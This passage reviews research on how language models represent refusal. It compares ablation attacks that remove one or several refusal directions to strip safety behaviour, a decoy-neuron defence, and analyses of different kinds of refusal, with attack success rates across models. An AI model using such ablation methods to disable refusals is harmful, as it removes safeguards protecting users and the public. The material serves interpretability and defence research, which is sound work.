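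Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, take the opposite approach and leave the refusal mechanism where it is. They rewrite a few little-used neurons so that harmful prompts trigger a large decoy signal at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who computes the difference in means then mostly measures the decoy. If the decoy part of the difference is ten times as long as the refusal part, the resulting direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the refusal direction.

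The defence cut the success rate of single-direction ablation to below 10 percent in six model families, from between 67 and 91 percent without it. On Llama-3-8B, the rate fell from 85.1 to 1.8 percent.

Muhamed and colleagues tested the defence against attacks that remove several directions, though none used directions from a self-organizing map. In one attack, the attacker estimates a direction, removes it, estimates another from the altered model, and repeats this up to eight times. Its highest success rate on Llama-3-8B was 65 percent, compared with 58 percent against the best of the defences that require retraining the model. Another attack removes the main directions of difference between harmful and harmless prompts all at once. Its success rate rose from 4 percent with one direction to 39 percent with sixteen.

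Spreading the decoy signal over more directions helps against attacks that remove several directions, but it makes each decoy weaker. When Muhamed and colleagues went from one group of decoys to four, the success rate of attacks that removed sixteen directions fell from 5 to 2 percent, while the success rate of attacks that removed one direction rose from 10 to 27 percent. A defender choosing the number of groups therefore has to guess how many directions the attacker will remove.

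One run of the defence takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with one to fifteen hours for the defences that retrain the model. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 68.1 to 66.8 percent and the conversation quality score from 7.9 to 7.4 out of 10. The share of harmless requests that sound harmful that the model answered fell from 94.8 to 91.6 percent, and a further edit raised it to 99.2 percent.

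## Measurements inside the model: what they say about how refusal is represented

Removing several directions often suppresses more refusal than removing one, but many different ways of representing refusal could produce that result. To learn more about the representation, Piras and colleagues also measured how removal changes the model's activations.

### Spread and distance

Piras and colleagues measured the spread of the harmful prompts, which is the average distance of their activations from the harmful mean. On Llama-2-7B, removing seven directions cut the spread from 5.85 to 1.25 and the distance between the harmful and harmless means from 8.82 to 2.18. They saw both distances fall in all eight models and concluded that removal makes the activations of harmful prompts more like those of harmless ones.

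Some of this shrinkage is guaranteed. Ablation subtracts a component, so on its own it can bring two activations closer together but never push them apart. For example, two activations that differ by (3, 4) are 5 apart, and removing the first axis leaves them 4 apart. Ablating directions that point to different regions of harmful prompts will remove much of the variation among those prompts, whatever that variation represents. Ablation at every layer also changes what later layers compute, so the subtraction alone doesn't determine the final distances. A fair test would compare this shrinkage with the shrinkage from removing directions that carry just as much variation but don't affect refusal, but the paper doesn't include one.

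On Llama-2-7B, the distance between the means and the spread of the harmful prompts also shrank by similar proportions. Their ratio was 1.5 before removal and 1.7 afterward, so by this measure the harmful prompts stayed as distinct from the harmless ones as before. On Qwen-14B, however, removing two directions cut the distance from 73.78 to 5.75 but the spread only from 41.04 to 18.39, so the ratio fell from 1.8 to 0.3.

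Attack success was higher when the spread was smaller, with a correlation between −0.83 and −0.98 in every model. But each correlation is calculated from only seven points, the unmodified model and the six edits. The unmodified model has the largest spread and the lowest success rate, so it can produce a strong correlation almost by itself. Without it, the correlation weakens from −0.86 to −0.45 on Llama-3-8B and from −0.94 to −0.42 on the hardened Mistral model, though it stays at −0.93 on Llama-2-7B. On the hardened model, removing seven directions instead of five reduced the spread further, but attack success fell. Piras and colleagues call the correlation preliminary.

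### Similar directions and separate clusters

Most of the map's directions were similar to one another and to the difference in means. This similarity is likely anyway, because every direction is computed by subtracting the same harmless mean. Given the distances measured on Llama-2-7B, two directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.69 if their units' offsets from the harmful mean were as long as the spread and otherwise unrelated. The same calculation gives 0.77 on Llama-3-8B, but a few pairs of directions there had similarities as low as 0.17. These low values are more informative than the high ones because they require units unusually far from the harmful mean.

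Piras and colleagues also asked whether the map's regions merely reproduce the categories of the dataset, such as hate speech and unqualified advice. They compared a map of four units with the dataset's four broad categories, using the silhouette score. For each activation, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group, and b its average distance to those in the nearest other group. Its score is

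(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

With a = 2 and b = 4, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the activation is closer to another group than to its own. The score averaged 0.408 for the map's groups and −0.168 for the dataset's categories.

The negative score shows that the four categories overlap heavily in activation space, so the map's regions don't just correspond to those categories, though they could still correspond to finer topics. The positive score is weaker evidence, because the algorithm fitted the map to the same activations used to compute the score. Even data without clusters can score well this way. For example, points spread evenly along a line score about 0.63 when split in the middle.

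All these measurements use activations on harmful prompts as a proxy for refusal, and the proxy is less accurate for some models than for others. Qwen-7B often complied with harmful prompts before any edit, so its activations on those prompts probably include many that did not lead to refusal.

### Directions found by other methods

The trained single direction in the earlier experiments came from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2025), who also trained concept cones. A cone contains all positive combinations of a few perpendicular directions, and each combination should control refusal. Adding the combination should cause refusals, and removing it should stop them without disturbing answers to harmless prompts.

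The researchers drew 256 directions at random from each cone and removed them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, the least effective directions in each cone got worse, and this happened sooner in small models.

Removing one direction can still affect a perpendicular one, because later layers work from the altered activation. When Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore searched for directions where removing one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activation unchanged at every layer. They found several, each generally less effective than the one before.

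On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers in this study also removed the independent directions together, although Piras and colleagues describe the study as removing directions only one at a time. Attack success rose with each added direction, and with four it exceeded the success from removing the difference in means. Removing differences in means from several layers together did not improve attack success, so the added independent directions have an effect that additional differences in means do not.

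Even so, several independent directions could contribute to a single decision. Suppose a model refuses whenever two signals add up to more than 10. If each signal is 7, removing either one stops refusal, so both qualify as refusal directions. If each is 12, removing one leaves 12, so under the same rule the model still refuses until both are removed.

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found directions with less compute, in seconds on a laptop. The method fits a flexible classifier to harmful and harmless activations and takes the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. On Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, removing one, three and five of these directions gave attack success rates of 20, 62 and 73 percent. No single direction in the comparison exceeded 23 percent. The results seemed to depend on model size. Removing the difference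 in means alone reached 80 percent on Qwen3-1.7B, while removing five directions reached only 19 percent on Qwen3-14B. Removing up to ten random directions left refusal unchanged on the two largest models, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the effect there.

One method in Winninger's comparison resembles the self-organizing map. It groups harmful prompts by topic, using their text rather than the model's activations, and computes a difference-in-means direction for each group. On Qwen3-4B, removing one, three and five of these directions gave 45, 63 and 91 percent. Directions from topic groups can therefore produce the same kind of gain as directions from map regions, which makes it harder to interpret the map's regions as parts of refusal itself.

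When Winninger added the main direction to activations on harmless prompts, Qwen3-8B refused. Adding the second direction caused some refusals but soon made the model produce nonsense, and the other minor directions had almost no effect. Removing the minor directions while keeping the main one was also much less effective. Winninger doesn't rule out an implementation error, but the results suggest that one direction drives refusal and the others help sustain it.

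In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing the activations of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters before and after they trained it to refuse disguised harmful requests. They split the change into perpendicular components. In later layers, the largest component predicted well whether the model would refuse. Smaller components responded to particular features of a prompt, such as role-play or a hypothetical framing, and strengthened or weakened the largest one.

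Pan and colleagues also fitted a single direction to predict refusal. It was nearly at right angles to the components, even though the best component predicted refusal almost as well in early layers. They suggest that a direction fitted this way blends several signals. Their method captures only what the extra training changed, so if the model could already recognise toxic content, that ability would not appear as a component.

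### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues assembled eleven sets of prompts that models refuse for different reasons. Six sets concern safety or content policy, two concern tasks beyond the model's abilities or questions that treat it as a person, and two concern incomplete or unanswerable requests. The last contains harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. For each set, they computed a difference in means on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

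In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between the directions for two kinds of refusal was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime nearly coincided (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and mistaken refusals were almost at right angles (−0.06). Repeated estimates of the direction for the same kind of refusal had similarities above 0.95, so random variation in the choice of prompts doesn't explain the differences.

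The directions might reflect the topic of the prompts rather than the reason for refusing. To check this, Joad and colleagues labelled the prompts by subject and found that every kind of refusal covered many subjects. They then rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, and computed new directions. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, adding the new direction raised refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the count by at most 7, which could be chance. Topic is probably not the whole explanation, but the evidence that the directions track the reason for refusing comes mainly from one rewrite.

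Although the directions differ, adding any of them had nearly the same effect on Gemma-2-9B. The test prompts were chosen so that the model initially refused half of the requests it should decline and half of the harmless ones. Adding a direction at high strength raised refusal to between 92 and 100 percent on the requests it should decline and between 93 and 100 percent on the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this to turning a single knob.

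Part of the agreement is a ceiling effect, since differences between directions can't be seen when a model refuses everything. At a moderate strength, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma-2-9B refuse 47 percent of harmless prompts, while the direction for crime made it refuse all of them. On Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests barely changed refusal rates even at the strength used for the main results.

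The wording of the refusals varied more. When the researchers added the personhood direction, which comes from questions that treat the model as a person, all 25 of Gemma-2-9B's responses cited its limits as an AI. With most safety directions, refusals mainly cited harm, ethics or the law. The contrast was weaker on the other two models, where the personhood direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

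Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. In Gemma-2-9B, removing a direction derived from safety prompts left at most 15 percent of the refusals on the safety sets and of the mistaken refusals. It left 34 to 45 percent of refusals on requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities, and on questions that treat the model as a person.

Joad and colleagues also report that a single direction from prompts mixed across all eleven kinds turned 87 percent of refusals into non-refusals on Qwen-7B, 70 percent on Llama-3-8B and 81 percent on Gemma-2-9B. This description doesn't match their detailed results, in which the Qwen figure comes from prompts in a single dataset and the other two are the best of five samples from a mix they had filtered. Unfiltered mixes averaged between 27 and 46 percent.

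One direction can therefore remove most refusals of many kinds, but mixing the prompts isn't enough to find it. The choice of prompts made a large difference. On Gemma-2-9B, one direction removed 2 percent of refusals and another removed 76 percent, though both were computed from the same dataset and the same number of prompts.

To explain why different directions act alike, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each of eleven kinds of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless ones it answered. About 880 of the top 1,000 features were the same for all eleven kinds. They describe these as a shared core that controls whether the model refuses. More specialised features, such as those for harassment or for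 audio the model can't process, shape how it refuses.

The size of this core is uncertain. Many features may never be active on either group of prompts, and would then all tie at zero. If the ranking lists tied features in a fixed order, the same ones would fill the bottom of every list and inflate the overlap. Adding only the top ten features for each kind gives better support. This also raised refusal, and random features had a much weaker effect.

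### Four readings

These results leave at least four accounts of how models represent refusal. They make different predictions:

| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A curved manifold | Moving an activation along the curve changes refusal smoothly, and a straight shortcut off the curve works less well |
| A flat subspace or cone | Mixtures of the directions work too, whether or not they lie near any data |
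| One shared component that a single average estimates badly | A better-estimated single direction works as well as several |
| Separate signals for harm and for refusing | Two directions do most of the work, and only one of them changes whether the model treats a request as harmful |

Several findings support the manifold account. Harmful prompts do not form one round cloud, and Piras and colleagues obtained a family of related directions from different regions of it. Removing several of these directions worked better than removing the trained single direction on all eight models. A surface that bends through many dimensions would also explain why refusal in Llama-2-7B decreased a little with each step. Winninger also cites Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), who saw a complex manifold in a nonlinear projection of refusal activations, although such projections can distort shapes.

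None of these results tests curvature, however. An uneven cloud of activations can be flat, and removing directions acts on a flat subspace whatever the shape of the data. A better test would move an activation from one map unit to the next, once along the supposed surface and once in a straight line, and compare how refusal changes. Gupta and colleagues ran a similar experiment on how a model represents weekdays, but none of these studies did so for refusal.

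A flat subspace is enough to explain why removing several directions works. Wollschläger and colleagues drew random mixtures from their cones, and many of these mixtures suppressed refusal, which favours this account. The stricter idea of a cone, in which every direction can also cause refusal, fits Winninger's minor directions poorly.

Removing several directions could also work better than removing one because the component they share was badly estimated. In the earlier example, with fraud at (10, 3) and weapons at (10, −3), refusal depended only on the first number. Neither direction lies exactly along the first axis, but their average, (10, 0), does. The plane of the two directions contains this average, so removing everything in the plane removes refusal completely, even though refusal depends on only one direction.

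This account predicts that a better estimate of a single direction will work about as well as several directions, and sometimes it does. A trained single direction nearly matched several on Gemma-2-9B, and Young's refined single-direction edit left less refusal on average than the map-based one. The difference between 2 and 76 percent in Joad and colleagues' results also shows how poor a direction found by averaging can be. On Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, though, each single direction in the comparisons by Piras and colleagues and Winninger was much less effective than several directions. Either these methods missed a good single direction, or refusal in those models has more than one part.

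Two such parts could be the signals that Zhao and colleagues found, one for judging a request harmful and one for refusing it. The difference in means compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it probably mixes both. The results for Llama-3-8B fit this account well, since removing two directions achieved most of what removing seven did. Those for Llama-2-7B do not, because its third and fourth directions each added about 20 points. A direct test would be to ask the edited model whether a request is harmful. If it still says yes but complies with the request, the edit has removed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal in place. Piras and colleagues did not run this test.

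These readings can be combined, except for the strict version of the single-component account. Pan et al. and Joad et al. both suggest that signals for harm, missing information or role-play could all feed a shared component that leads to refusal. The number of directions an edit must remove would then depend on how many of those signals can trigger refusal without the others, which could differ between models.
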